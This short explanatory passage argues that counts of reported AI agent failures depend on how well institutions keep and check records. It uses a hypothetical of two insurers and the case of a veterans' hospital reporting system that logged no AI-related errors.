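The number of reports also depends on an institution's records. A failure becomes a case report only if someone notices it, connects it to the agent, has evidence and makes it public. Suppose two insurers' agents each commit 1,000 violations a year. The first insurer keeps full logs, checks them and confirms 400. The second keeps almost no logs and learns of 10 from customers who saved screenshots. Judged by confirmed cases alone, the second insurer's agent would look 40 times safer.

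The safety-reporting system at the veterans' hospitals receives about 180,000 submissions a year, but inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. Staff may have recorded errors by their effect on the patient without mentioning that a chat tool had helped write the note. The health service now plans to add a category for AI and train staff to use it, so the number of reported incidents will probably rise.
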